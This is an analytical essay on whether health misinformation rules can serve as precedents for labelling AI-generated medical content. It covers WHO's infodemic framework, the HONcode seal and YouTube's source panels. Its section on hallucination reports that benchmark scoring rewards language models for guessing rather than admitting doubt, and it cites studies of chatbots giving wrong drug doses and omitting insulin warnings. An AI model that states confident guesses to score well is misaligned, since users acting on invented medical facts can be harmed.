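# Health Misinformation Rules as a Precedent for Labelling AI-Generated Medical Content

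## What an infodemic is and what a label on medical content can say

Health misinformation rules are the laws, platform policies and voluntary standards that public bodies and companies use against false medical content. Some require that a claim be true or that whoever makes it hold evidence for it. Others require only disclosure, such as who published a claim or how it was produced. Most of these rules were developed for content that many people could see at once, such as advertisements, packaging, websites and social media posts. Generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, now also supplies medical guidance, mostly through chatbots such as ChatGPT. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Lawmakers who want to label or police chatbots' answers can borrow from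 decades of older rules, but it is unclear whether those rules would work for chatbots.

### Infodemic, misinformation and disinformation

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the word "infodemic" early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Framework for Managing the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), a paper that came out of a WHO consultation, defines it as an overabundance of information, some accurate and some not, that occurs during an epidemic. WHO's current topic page, *Infodemic*, rewords the definition but keeps the idea of "too much information". Accurate information is part of the problem under both definitions, because someone who finds forty pages of advice about a fever, most of them sound, may still not know what to do. WHO's response, infodemic management, is to monitor what people ask and believe, and to answer with trusted information.

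A chatbot relieves the overload by giving the user one answer instead of many, but the user no longer sees the other answers they might have checked it against.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. Definitions vary widely. WHO's *Addressing mpox misinformation* reserves "misinformation" for unintentionally false content, and the National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) cites a review of health research that found 75 different definitions of misinformation and related terms. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, left intent out of their own definition because it belongs to the person who shares a claim, not to the claim itself, and is very hard to establish once the claim has passed through a network of people.

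The case for leaving intent out is stronger for AI output. Bandeira, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viewpoint on the Intersection Among Health Information, Misinformation, and Generative AI Technologies* that a false passage may result partly from the user's prompt, the training data, the developer's safeguards and the model's own errors. People can use a chatbot to write disinformation, but a false answer to a sincere question about a rash usually involves no intent to deceive, so a rule that punishes only deceit would miss it.

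### Four marks on one sentence

The advice "Adults can take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every four hours" is wrong because it leaves out the daily limit, although both of its numbers appear in good guidance. (Americans know paracetamol as acetaminophen, or Tylenol.) *Paracetamol for adults*, a page from the UK's National Health Service, gives one or two tablets as a dose and four hours as the minimum gap. It also sets a limit of eight tablets in 24 hours, and someone who followed the advice around the clock would take twelve. Too much paracetamol can damage the liver.

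Four kinds of mark could go on that sentence, and they behave very differently when somebody repairs it.

| Mark | What the reader learns from it | On the faulty sentence | After a writer adds the eight-tablet limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy label | How far evidence supports this particular claim | "Misleading: the limit is eight tablets in 24 hours" | Becomes "Supported by evidence" |
| Provenance label | How the content came about | "AI-generated" | No change |
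| Source label | Who published it, and whether that publisher meets a standard | "From a certified health website" | No change |
| Disclaimer | A general warning, whether or not this content is wrong | "Not a substitute for medical advice" | No change |

If a chatbot produced the faulty twelve-tablet advice, a provenance label saying so would be true, but the advice would still be dangerous. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for attaching a signed record to a digital file. The record can list where the file originated, what edits people made and whether AI took part, and a cryptographic check reveals any later tampering. C2PA warns in its explainer that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true".

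Readers do not fully separate how content was made from whether it is true. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments in which Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first, with 3,223 participants, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, even though the label does not rate the claim's accuracy. The effect was small, about half that of the label "Manipulated". Every image in these experiments was misleading, so lower belief was always the right result, which it would not be for accurate content. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI label also made true news headlines seem less accurate, because people assumed that AI had made up the whole story.

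According to the literature review in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), labels can also have the side effect of raising belief in misleading AI content that carries no label. In *Generative AI and health misinformation*, Nan (2026) reads the evidence as showing that AI labels do not reliably reduce belief in misinformation. The findings on the size and direction of labels' effects are mixed, but some readers do seem to treat a provenance label as a crude accuracy label. For those readers, it would count against the corrected paracetamol advice as well as the faulty version.

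Source labels fail in a different way. A hospital website might meet every condition of its quality seal and still lose the line about eight tablets when an editor shortens the page. Certified sources also repeat what experts currently believe, and experts revise their views. The National Academies recall an early consensus that COVID-19 spread through surfaces, until evidence accumulated that it spread through the air. An anonymous blog with no seal, meanwhile, can give correct information by copying the NHS dose word for word.

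A disclaimer appears on good and bad advice alike, so it cannot help people tell them apart. At best, it prompts them to check. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 invented chatbot exchanges about symptoms, some with warnings such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose". The warnings had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion, and 36% of participants rated a wrong answer about a headache with visual disturbance as accurate. The study is weak evidence for the effect of disclaimers alone, because the scenarios also differed in tone and accuracy and participants only reported what they would do. Still, it gives little reason to expect much from a stock warning.

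### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building an LLM, the model learns to generate text with the same statistical patterns as a vast body of training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this produces plausible falsehoods ("hallucinations") even if every sentence in the training text is true. The paper proves that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones, with correction terms that are often small. Sorting is easy where facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, but a model cannot reliably sort facts that are arbitrary and rare. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because it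 has learned what a birthday looks like and gives a plausible date. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The second stage, post-training, is meant to reduce such errors and partly does. But developers compare models on tests that mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Guessing can only raise the score, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits doubt. Kalai and colleagues think this is why confident errors persist, and they propose changing how the main tests are scored. Nan notes that older studies may overstate some failures and that newer models have better safeguards, including retrieving documents to ground an answer. These safeguards reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

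In medicine, one would expect AI errors to concentrate where the literature is thin, as it is on drug doses for critically ill patients with failing kidneys. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) put three such dosing problems to the free versions of six AI tools in mid-2025. One of Claude's answers correctly calculated how fast a kidney-replacement machine would clear an antibiotic from a 10 kg toddler, but then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, where the literature supports 800 to 1,200. A hurried reader who saw the equations would probably trust the dose.

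The same team also asked a tool the same question three times, in fresh browser sessions. On average, the highest daily dose exceeded the lowest by 50% for OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, and by 469% for ChatGPT. In the worst case, the highest dose was eleven times the lowest. Current models may be more consistent, but Hambrick and colleagues attribute the variation to the probabilistic way these systems generate language, not to a fault in one product.

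An AI answer is less permanent than a web page. If a page gives a wrong dose, a pharmacist can find it, complain and have it fixed. A chatbot's wrong dose appears once, on one person's screen, and the next person who asks may get a different answer. Unlike an advertisement, an AI answer usually isn't meant to sell anything. This matters legally because some of the strongest rules on health claims apply to sellers.

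The answer also responds to one user's situation, or to as much of it as the user typed in. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (Healey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions from imaginary parents of children with type 1 diabetes and high blood sugar, who asked what to do right away. Rapid-acting insulin keeps lowering blood sugar for several hours, so advice to give a dose can be right for one child but cause life-threateningly low blood sugar in another who had insulin an hour ago. Depending on the model, between a third and nearly all of the answers recommended an immediate dose without adequate warning about insulin already in the child's body. This failure almost disappeared when the question mentioned a recent dose or meal.

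### Five questions for any rule

To apply a rule against false medical content, someone has to know who the speaker is, what exactly the claim is, who decides whether it is true, how to find a violation, and what happens after one is found. These questions are easy to answer for a magazine advertisement for a slimming pill. The advertiser is the speaker, the claim is in print, a regulator or court weighs the evidence, anyone can look for violations by buying the magazine, and the advertiser can be made to stop or pay. An older rule can be applied to AI-generated content only to the extent that the same five questions can be answered for that content.

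The speaker is the hardest to identify. It could be the company that trained the model, the company that put it into a product, or the user whose prompt produced the answer. Nan warns that spreading responsibility across all three leaves gaps, because each can blame another.

An official can check the claim in the paracetamol sentence against the NHS page because its wording is fixed. The insulin advice is faulty because it omits a warning, and whether it would harm a particular child depends on facts the model was never given. An official would need the whole conversation, and perhaps the child's medical record, to judge it.

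Who decides what is true was already a difficult question, and AI changes it less. HHS, the US health department, measures misinformation against "the best available evidence at the time" in its *Surgeon General's Advisory on Building a Healthy Information Environment*, and the National Academies' definition has a similar clause. The time matters because evidence changes. Whether hydroxychloroquine helped against COVID-19 was an open question for some months in 2020, until studies showed that it did not. The National Academies add that the bodies that declare a consensus have power and biases of their own, and may discount dissenters who turn out to be right. AI adds developers to those who decide. A developer who builds a view of the evidence into a model decides for all its users, and Nan worries that a contested judgement then looks like a neutral technical output.

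Finding a violation normally starts with somebody seeing the content, but regulators cannot see private chats. They can put their own questions to a chatbot, as researchers do, but the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Healey and colleagues would have found almost nothing wrong if they had mentioned a recent insulin dose in every question.

Deleting the twelve-tablet sentence from a website protects later visitors, but deleting a chatbot's answer protects nobody, because the one person it was meant for has already read it and the model can generate the same mistake again in other words. To provide a remedy, an order would have to change the model's behaviour, make a company pay, or reach the user who got the wrong dose.

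## The WHO framework for managing infodemics

WHO's framework for managing infodemics is a non-binding list of 50 actions that governments, health bodies, journalists and technology companies could take to address misinformation and information overload in a health emergency. WHO compiled it in spring 2020 from ideas people submitted during a webinar, and later added a manual, a skills guide and training courses. The list contains almost nothing about labels. For AI, the routine of infodemic management that grew out of the list is more useful.

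### How 594 ideas became 50 actions

On 15 February 2020, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the Munich Security Conference that fake news was spreading faster and more easily than the virus. WHO held an online consultation on the infodemic on 7 and 8 April. According to *Framework for Managing the COVID-19 Infodemic*, 1,483 people from 111 countries and territories registered. Participants heard 19 talks and typed proposals into Slido, an audience-polling tool, where others could vote for the proposals or reply to them. WHO lists two Facebook employees among the speakers.

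Participants had submitted 594 ideas on Slido by the time submissions closed on 9 April. WHO's analysts merged similar ideas, looked at how often each came up and how many likes and replies it received, and condensed them into 50 actions in five areas.

| Area | Share of ideas | Final actions | Example of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking evidence and information | 18% | 11 | Coordinate research summaries across countries to avoid duplicate work |
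| Explaining the science and answering misinformation | 20% | 17 | Debunk the most harmful myths |
| Amplifying trusted messages | 44% | 11 | Translate and adapt material for local communities |
| Measuring the infodemic | 12% | 6 | Monitor people's questions, opinions and attitudes |
| Coordination and governance | 6% | 5 | Consider setting up national task forces |

This procedure measured what was popular with people who already cared about the subject. About a third of registrants came from universities and research, and only 9% from governments or public health authorities. They mostly wanted good information to reach more people, and few had ideas about who should be in charge.

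The consultation paper mentions regulation once, briefly. It says that work is needed to "introduce effective regulatory approaches" that limit the impact of misinformation, but does not specify them. In the next sentence, it recommends partnerships between health authorities, journalists, fact-checkers and platforms.

The full list of actions appears in WHO's *Tracker for Infodemic Management Activities*, a form on which organisations can report what they are doing. The actions for governments are mostly organisational. Governments should set up teams that can summarise new evidence quickly, a national mechanism for communicating risk, and a coordinating body, although two of these three requests begin with "consider".

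The requests about platforms are worded more firmly. The list says someone should "ensure" that social media companies respond to misinformation and adopt policies that support the sharing of material from WHO and national authorities. It also suggests a way for users to report misinformation, and terms of use that better fit local information laws. That last change could do harm in a country whose information laws punish criticism of the government. But the list gives nobody the power to ensure any of this, and a company that ignores it faces no consequence.

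None of the 50 actions requires a label, but two propose something similar. One proposes tools that rank scientific sources by "provenance, timeliness and credibility", as a kind of "evidence barometer". This would be a source label, since "provenance" here means where a finding comes from, not whether a machine wrote it. The other proposes giving web readers a "likelihood of fakeness" score, which software would calculate from collections of known misinformation and trusted content. This automated accuracy label would probably be unreliable for the faulty paracetamol advice, which is dangerous only because of what it leaves out.

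The list includes AI as a tool for such work and "bots" as a way to distribute official information. It does not cover AI as an author of medical advice.

### From a rumour to a response

WHO and UNICEF's *How to build an infodemic insights report in six steps* (2023) sets out infodemic management as a routine for staff in health ministries and similar bodies. The team picks a question, chooses data sources, analyses them together, develops recommendations, writes a report, and then circulates it and tracks what people do in response.

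The data come from social listening, the systematic collection of people's questions, worries and beliefs. Staff can use social media, search trends, press inquiries, hotline logs, community meetings and calls to poison-control centres. The manual recommends at least three sources, because a belief that turns up in several unrelated places is more likely to be one that people actually hold. Staff also look for "information voids", where people want credible information and cannot find it. They then check the claims they have collected against the evidence, often with help from a specialist.

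In one of the manual's examples, a rumour log contains many claims that antibiotics cure COVID-19. The same belief appears in two other data sources, and mentions have risen sharply since the last report, so the team rates the risk as moderate. It also learns that some customers have easily obtained prescriptions from pharmacists. The team recommends new answers for health workers to use, a correction for fact-checking networks, and work with the national pharmacists' association on how its members advise customers. The response does not include removing posts or punishing whoever started the rumour.

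The risk rating depends on how far and how fast a story is spreading, how strongly people react, and whether it seems to change their behaviour. WHO and UNICEF warn against judging risk by volume alone. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, people in Europe and North America talked about Ebola a great deal on social media, although the risk of it spreading there was extremely low. But a rumour that refugees cannot get a vaccine might circulate in just one small community and still do serious harm.

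According to the manual, "the health authority does not regulate the Internet", and staff should not recommend forced take-downs. Without a government policy behind them, such demands would probably fail and could cause unintended harm.

WHO had already described the staff who would do this work in a competency framework, developed with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and released on 20 September 2021. *WHO competency framework for health authorities and institutions to manage infodemics* (Rubinelli, Purnat and colleagues, 2022) explains that the framework is based on interviews with about 25 experts and two review panels. It covers four domains: running infodemic management as a whole, listening and informing, detecting and countering misinformation, and strengthening health systems. Institutions can use it to write job descriptions or plan training. Rubinelli and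 colleagues state that it is not a regulatory document. One interviewee raised the idea of blocking people's accounts but dismissed it as "not feasible in a complex system".

Some countries have put the routine into practice. *Establishing Infodemic Management in Germany* (Boender, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes how the country's national public health institute built its own system for social listening and insight reports. *Managing an infodemic in the global south* (Combrink, Mkungeka and colleagues, 2026) reviews the national COVID-19 social listening reports that South Africa produced from 2021.

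### Thin evidence that it works

*Management of infodemics in outbreaks or health crises*, a systematic review by Abuhaloob, Purnat and colleagues (2024), is the most direct attempt to assess whether infodemic management works. They narrowed 945 records to 29 studies, all about COVID-19. They conclude that most of the interventions were effective, but call the quality of the evidence "not robust".

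The second half of that conclusion deserves more weight than the first. About a third of the studies only described how information was flowing, mostly by searching the web and scientific databases, and others were surveys. A Spanish information hub reached a million users in March 2020, but reach does not measure whether they changed their behaviour. The clearest improvement was among Italian medical students, whose average score for digital health literacy rose from 2.9 to 4.2 after a course on judging medical information. Such a course might not work as well for a frightened public in a pandemic.

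Tina Purnat, one of the review's authors, also co-wrote the original framework and the manual. That does not make the review wrong, and its authors acknowledge that many health authorities have presented projects at WHO conferences without ever publishing an evaluation. WHO's own tracker may not have helped, because it has fields for an activity's status, reach and contact person, but not for its results.

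Work on digital tools has a similar weakness. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies Against Health Misinformation* (Cianciulli, Santoro and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies, 34 of them on monitoring. Only four gave a sample size for human participants, and the median was 150. Much of the evidence relies on stand-ins for health outcomes. One system recognised anti-vaccine content on Instagram with more than 97% accuracy, but a health ministry would also want to know whether anyone got vaccinated because of it.

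It is also unclear how widely people follow WHO's routine. *Understanding Interventions to Address Infodemics Through Epidemiological, Socioecological, and Environmental Health Models* classified 379 interventions. Only 19% involved social listening, and 7% involved assessing whether an infodemic was serious enough to need a response.

### Is misinformation really like a virus?

The word "infodemic" suggests that false beliefs are something people catch. WHO takes this comparison quite far in its competency framework, which links social listening to disease surveillance and refers to flattening the curve of an infodemic.

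*Autopsy of a metaphor* (Simon and Camargo, 2021) argues that information does not spread like a virus, because people choose what to read, doubt some of it, and share it for many reasons, including to mock it. It also argues that careless use of the metaphor can do more harm than good and contribute to government overreach. Comparing falsehoods to germs can make suppressing them seem like a health measure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Are we really living in an infodemic?* adds that talk of an infodemic crisis can distract from the structural causes of problems such as vaccine misinformation. It warns that the result could be ineffective policies at best and human rights violations at worst.

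A second line of criticism disputes common factual claims about misinformation. *Misinformation on Misinformation* (Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, 2023) lists six misconceptions, including that falsehoods spread faster than the truth, which is close to what Tedros suggested in Munich. Altay and colleagues argue that such findings depend heavily on how researchers define misinformation. They add that clicks and shares are poor evidence of belief, that people are more often uninformed than misinformed, and that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

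The framework's supporters have some answers. WHO's definition of an infodemic includes accurate information, so the concept does not depend on falsehoods being common. Abuhaloob and colleagues share part of the complaint. They cite estimates that between 0.2% and 28.8% of social media posts on health topics contain misinformation, and they criticise projects that look only at misinformation. The width of that range mostly reflects differences in topic and definition. The refugee example is a better answer, because a rumour can be rare overall and still matter a great deal to the few people who hear it.

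There is less evidence that misinformation changes what people do. Cianciulli and colleagues cite a study from Taiwan in which weekly vaccination rates were lower when fake news was more common. That is only a correlation, and bad news about a vaccine could have caused both.

The critics seem right about the epidemic metaphor and about the tendency to confuse volume with harm. The metaphor fits chatbots even less well than social media, because one user's wrong answer does not spread to the next user. A model that keeps making the same mistake is more like a faulty batch of medicine. But the critics' reassurance applies poorly to chatbots. Someone who reads an anti-vaccine page may well have gone looking for it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to take usually has no view to confirm and intends to act on the answer.

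### Misinformation enters international law, and the United States leaves

Binding health law now includes a few words on misinformation. The International Health Regulations, the main international rules on disease outbreaks, require each country to maintain certain "core capacities". On 1 June 2024, WHO's member states adopted amendments that made addressing misinformation and disinformation part of one of these capacities, risk communication. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. They do not define "addressing", so a government could plausibly comply by running a good website and employing a press officer, and they set no penalty for failing to comply.

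The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025, requires little more. It commits its parties to improve public understanding of pandemics and access to evidence-based information, and its preamble mentions preventing misinformation. It also states that it gives WHO's secretariat no power to dictate national laws. States cannot sign it until they have agreed on an annex on sharing pathogen samples, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

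On 18 July 2025 the US government rejected the amended regulations. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that they could lead to censorship. The United States, whose CDC had helped to write the competency framework, left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. WHO can still publish advice for US companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but their government has rejected the one binding text that mentions misinformation.

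### WHO's advice on AI, and its own chatbot

WHO has asked for much tougher rules on AI than it ever did on social media. On 18 January 2024 it published guidance on large multimodal models, AI models that can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. Its more than 40 recommendations include that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve models meant for health care, and that they require independent audits after large-scale release. These recommendations would become obligations on companies if a government adopted them. A gap would remain even then, because a company can say that its general-purpose chatbot is not meant for medicine while millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

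Less than three months later, WHO began supplying AI health information itself. On 2 April 2024 it launched S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health), a talking on-screen character that answered questions in eight languages about subjects such as diet, smoking and stress. Within weeks, Bloomberg reported that S.A.R.A.H. had given made-up names of clinics in San Francisco and described an approved Alzheimer's drug as still in trials.

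WHO had warned users that S.A.R.A.H.'s answers might not be accurate. Its notice also said that WHO took no responsibility for what the AI produced, and that the output did not represent WHO's views. S.A.R.A.H. carried the name of the world's best-known health authority, which is about as strong a source label as exists, but a disclaimer told users not to rely on its answers. This weakens the case that trusted sources will solve the problem, because WHO's name on the character did not mean that WHO stood behind what it said.

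### AI as the listener

The newest work on infodemic management often treats AI as a monitoring tool. *Artificial intelligence and infodemic management* (Cianciulli, Santoro and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a process with four steps. Online platforms supply data, AI looks for patterns, public health experts interpret them, and institutions decide what to do. Rules on ethics, transparency and accountability apply throughout. The paper argues that the last step is the weak point, since many monitoring projects remain pilots or research exercises that never reach a decision-maker.

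That diagnosis is plausible, but nobody has yet tested the proposed solution. Cianciulli and colleagues based their conceptual model on the 63 studies in their earlier review, and they say it still needs formal validation. *Beyond explainability*, another 2026 paper, offers a six-part framework for using generative AI in public health surveillance, with steps such as checking systems for bias and including marginalised groups. Like the model, it is a proposal that institutions can choose whether to adopt.

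Nan takes a wider view, in which the same technology produces, detects and corrects misinformation, and influences what people do as a result. These roles affect one another. For example, a health ministry might use one language model to find false claims written by another, and a third to draft the reply. Nan points out that such detectors can miss harmful advice or flag legitimate information, and that they work less well in some languages than in others. A ministry that relied on them might hear least from the communities that already have the most trouble getting reliable information.

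### What can be borrowed from a framework without sanctions

The WHO framework is a decent precedent for deciding what is true. Health authorities review the evidence, publish their view and change it when the evidence changes. Because they do not punish anyone, they can act before they are certain, and people remain free to disagree if the authorities are wrong. A body that checked chatbots against current medical guidance could work the same way. Rules enforced by fines need a higher standard of proof.

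Social listening is harder to apply to chatbots because it relies on what people say in public or tell a health service, while conversations with chatbots are private and often far more intimate than a social media post. Surveillance was a concern even before chatbots, and *Ethical Considerations in Infodemic Management* found it in 27% of the papers it reviewed. A health authority could ask developers which health topics come up most instead of reading the chats. It could also look for injuries through poison-control calls, which are already on WHO and UNICEF's list of data sources. If staff asked callers where they got their dose, they might find the advice that led to twelve paracetamol tablets a day, but only after somebody had taken them.

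The risk ratings would need to change as well. They give more weight to stories that spread, and a chatbot's answer to one parent does not spread. The insulin advice that Healey and colleagues tested would score very low, although several models repeatedly made the same dangerous omission. It would make more sense to rate a fault by how often a model repeats it and how badly it could hurt someone.

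Once an authority has found a fault, the framework offers persuasion and partnership, which can be useful. During the pandemic, WHO arranged for Google, Facebook, TikTok and others to promote its material, and similar arrangements could give chatbots up-to-date guidance to draw on. Nan cautions that models that look up documents can still make mistakes when those documents are old or incomplete, so somebody would have to keep the guidance current and complete.

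But all of this depends on a developer's goodwill. The framework cannot make a company share its data, repair a model that it knows has given a dangerous answer, tell users that they are reading AI output, or compensate someone who took the wrong dose. A legislator who wants any of those things will need rules that create legal duties.

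## Quality seals and source labels for health information

Quality seals and other source labels for health information create no legal duties. They go further than WHO's list of actions, however, because a publisher has to meet conditions to get the mark and can lose it. The Health On the Net Foundation (HON), a non-profit in Geneva, certified websites this way from 1996 until it closed in December 2022. YouTube began labelling videos from hospitals, universities and government agencies in 2021.

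### How a website earned the HONcode seal

HON's code of conduct, the HONcode, had eight principles. A certified website had to state its authors' qualifications, say that its information did not replace a doctor, protect visitors' privacy, cite and date its sources, back up its claims about treatments, give contact details, disclose its funding, and keep advertising separate from editorial content.

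Certification was voluntary. After an editor applied, a HON reviewer searched the site for a passage that satisfied each principle, saved the passage, and told the editor what to add if something was missing. Boyer and Dolamic (2015), in *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, explain that reviewers stopped looking for a principle once they had found it on one page, so one well-referenced article could count for a whole site. Boyer, Gaudinat and colleagues (2017), in *Accessing Reliable Health Information on the Web*, report that an audit took 80 minutes on average. HON repeated the review every year and could withdraw the seal.

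The reviewers did not check facts. HON's certification "does not evaluate the veracity of the site's content", as Boyer and colleagues put it.

Three senior reviewers each assessed the same 36 websites. They agreed least often, 74% of the time, on the principle about backing up claims, which was the one closest to accuracy. They agreed on contact details 95% of the time, presumably because spotting an email address is much easier than deciding whether a claim has enough support.

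The scheme was large for a voluntary one, but most health websites never applied. *Evolution of health web certification through the HONcode experience* (Boyer, Baujard and Geissbuhler, 2011) reports that HON had certified more than 7,400 websites in 102 countries by the end of 2010. By then France had also made HON the official certifier of French health websites. WebMD and Healthline later carried the seal. *Review Of Internet Health Information Quality Initiatives* (Risk and Dzenowagis, 2001) cited an estimate of over 100,000 health websites at a time when about 3,000 displayed HON's logo. *Misinformation of COVID-19 on the Internet* (2020) found the seal on only two of the 110 websites it examined.

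### Were certified websites more accurate?

Certified websites were more open about who wrote and paid for them. In 2008 HON and the French health authority found that 89% of websites certified six to eight months earlier met all eight principles, against 0.6% of French health websites that had never applied. About one in nine certified sites therefore no longer met all eight. HON was testing compliance with its own principles, and part of the gap between the two groups may reflect which publishers chose to apply.

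The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The most favourable study is *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information* (2002), in which Fallis and Frické checked 100 web pages about treating fever in children against authoritative advice. Pages tended to be more accurate if they had HON's logo, an organisation's domain or a copyright notice. Since a copyright notice has nothing to do with medicine, all three may simply be signs of a careful publisher.

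*Commonly cited website quality criteria are not effective* (2008) tested whether general quality criteria could identify inaccurate web pages. Two clinicians read 343 pages about breast cancer and found 41 inaccurate statements on 18 of them. None of 15 common quality criteria reliably identified those pages, alone or in combination. Topic was a better predictor, as pages that covered alternative medicine had about 16 times the odds of containing an error. With only 18 inaccurate pages, the study could have missed a modest effect, though one that small would not help readers much.

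In *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites*, Ling, de Pieri and colleagues (2024) scored the top 20 search results about statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, against a 40-point checklist. The eight websites with the seal averaged 16 points and the twelve without it averaged 13.25, but the difference was not significant in this small sample. Wikipedia, which had no seal, scored highest with 23. None of the 20 sites contradicted the checklist, but they lost points for leaving out information such as the warning against taking statins during pregnancy. Readers cannot easily notice such omissions.

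Two studies rated websites with DISCERN, a standard questionnaire for assessing written information about treatments. *Readability and Quality of Online Information on Osteoarthritis* (2019) found that certified websites scored higher, but *The Value of Web-Based Patient Education Materials on Transarterial Chemoembolization* (2021), a review of websites about a liver cancer treatment, found that they did not score significantly higher. In the osteoarthritis study, the Health On the Net Foundation (HON) had certified 80% of the websites from for-profit organisations and none from professional societies, so a missing seal was weak evidence of poor quality.

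Overall, the seal looks like a good sign of transparency and a weak sign of accuracy.

### Readers misread the seal or ignored it

In *Health information seals of approval*, Burkell (2004) asked 61 Canadian undergraduates which of 28 criteria they would expect a seal on a health website to reflect. They rated accuracy highest, at 9.5 out of 10, and also expected a seal to cover the things they felt least able to judge for themselves. That expectation is sensible, but HON mostly checked things that a reader with enough time could have checked alone, such as whether the page had a date and a named author.

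The misunderstanding did limited harm, because few people seem to have looked at the logo. Eysenbach and Köhler (2002), in *How do consumers search for and appraise health information*, watched 17 people in Germany search the web for answers to health questions. Some of the websites they visited carried HON's logo, but nobody clicked on it. People's claims about checking sources were also a poor guide to what they did. In earlier focus groups, people had said they judged a website mainly by its source, but when the researchers later asked 12 of the participants where their answers came from, they could name the website or its owner for only 18 of 86 answers. The questions were not about the participants' own health, and a worried patient might take more care.

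HON tried to make the seal more visible with a browser extension that displayed it in search results, but people had to know about the extension and install it. From 2006 to 2009, HON also labelled certified pages in a Google service for specialised searches. Boyer and colleagues report that users ignored the service and that it made no money. They concede that HON did more to educate website editors than to influence readers.

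### Why HON closed

In September 2022 HON announced on its website that it would shut down on 15 December, because it was "no longer possible to maintain it". Najeeb Al-Shorbaji, a former WHO director, wrote in an online health forum that HON's head, Célia Boyer, had warned him more than a year earlier that a lack of funding might force it to close. His account is second-hand, but it is consistent with HON's earlier position. Risk and Dzenowagis pointed out in 2001 that the scheme was vulnerable because it depended on outside funding, most of which came from the canton of Geneva.

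HON began charging for annual reviews in 2014. Fees ranged from €50 for a non-profit website to €325 for a prominent commercial one. If a yearly review took as long as the average audit, reviewing 7,400 websites would have taken almost 10,000 hours of expert work a year, or about six full-time staff, not counting complaints or administration. A €50 fee would have brought in less than €40 per hour of expert work. Higher fees would have driven away small charities and made HON more dependent on the companies it was judging.

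WHO had also considered marking trusted websites by reserving web addresses ending in ".health" for them. Zielinski (2023), in *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued' (7)*, a forum post by a former WHO official, recalls that WHO applied twice to run such a domain. ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, rejected both applications, and a commercial operator now runs ".health". An address is harder to overlook or fake than a logo, but WHO would still have needed staff to decide which websites qualified.

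The UK has a working successor to HON's seal, the PIF TICK. The Patient Information Forum, a British non-profit, awards it to organisations that produce health information. *An infodemiology study on exploring the quality and reliability of colorectal cancer* describes the PIF TICK as the UK's only quality mark for trustworthy health information. An organisation has to meet ten criteria for how it produces its material, including how it uses evidence and involves patients. A 2026 proposal for AI health answers would build on this mark. Like HON's seal, the PIF TICK should make errors less likely, but it does not certify that any particular sentence is correct.

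### YouTube's health panels

Unlike HON, YouTube had money and controlled the page people were already looking at. In March 2021 it sponsored a project at the National Academy of Medicine, part of the National Academies, to work out how a platform could recognise credible health sources. Scientific American's *YouTube’s Plan to Showcase Credible Health Information Is Flawed, Experts Warn* (2021) puts the funding at $100,000. This was a conflict of interest, since YouTube was paying for criteria that it intended to use. But the six authors took no payment, and YouTube's staff attended only the first hour of their first meeting.

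The National Academy of Medicine discussion paper *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media* (2021) sets out three principles for credible sources. It gives its authors' views, not the Academy's official position. Under the first principle, a source should be science-based, meaning consistent with the best evidence available at the time. Second, it should be objective, taking steps to reduce conflicts of interest and other bias. Third, it should be transparent and accountable, disclosing its conflicts, its errors and the limits of its information.

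Members of the public had asked for a simple rating system, but the authors refused to set a numerical threshold because the attributes they listed under each principle were not equally important. They also accepted that platforms could not vet every source at once, so as a first step a platform could presume that accredited hospitals and universities, indexed medical journals and government bodies were credible. Accreditation is, as the paper says, "an imperfect proxy", because a body that accredits a hospital examines how it treats patients and may never review its videos.

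The paper attached several conditions to this shortcut. Platforms should also assess content, preferably through an independent body that no single company funds. A source that stops meeting the principles should visibly lose its mark. Platforms should use a factual description such as "Accredited Health Care Organization" rather than call anyone "credible", and let viewers draw their own conclusions.

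YouTube now puts a panel under health videos that describes their source, and collects videos from eligible channels on a "health content shelf" in search results. According to YouTube's help pages, WHO and the Academy brought together international experts in 2022 to review the principles for use outside the United States. Another expert panel, convened with the Council of Medical Specialty Societies, then extended them to individuals. Doctors and other licensed health professionals in some countries can apply, and YouTube checks that their licence is active. In the UK, NHS organisations certify themselves against an NHS standard for creating health content.

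Checking a licence takes little effort and excludes people who falsely call themselves doctors. But a licence only covers treating patients within a field, so a licensed dermatologist can still post false claims about vaccines.

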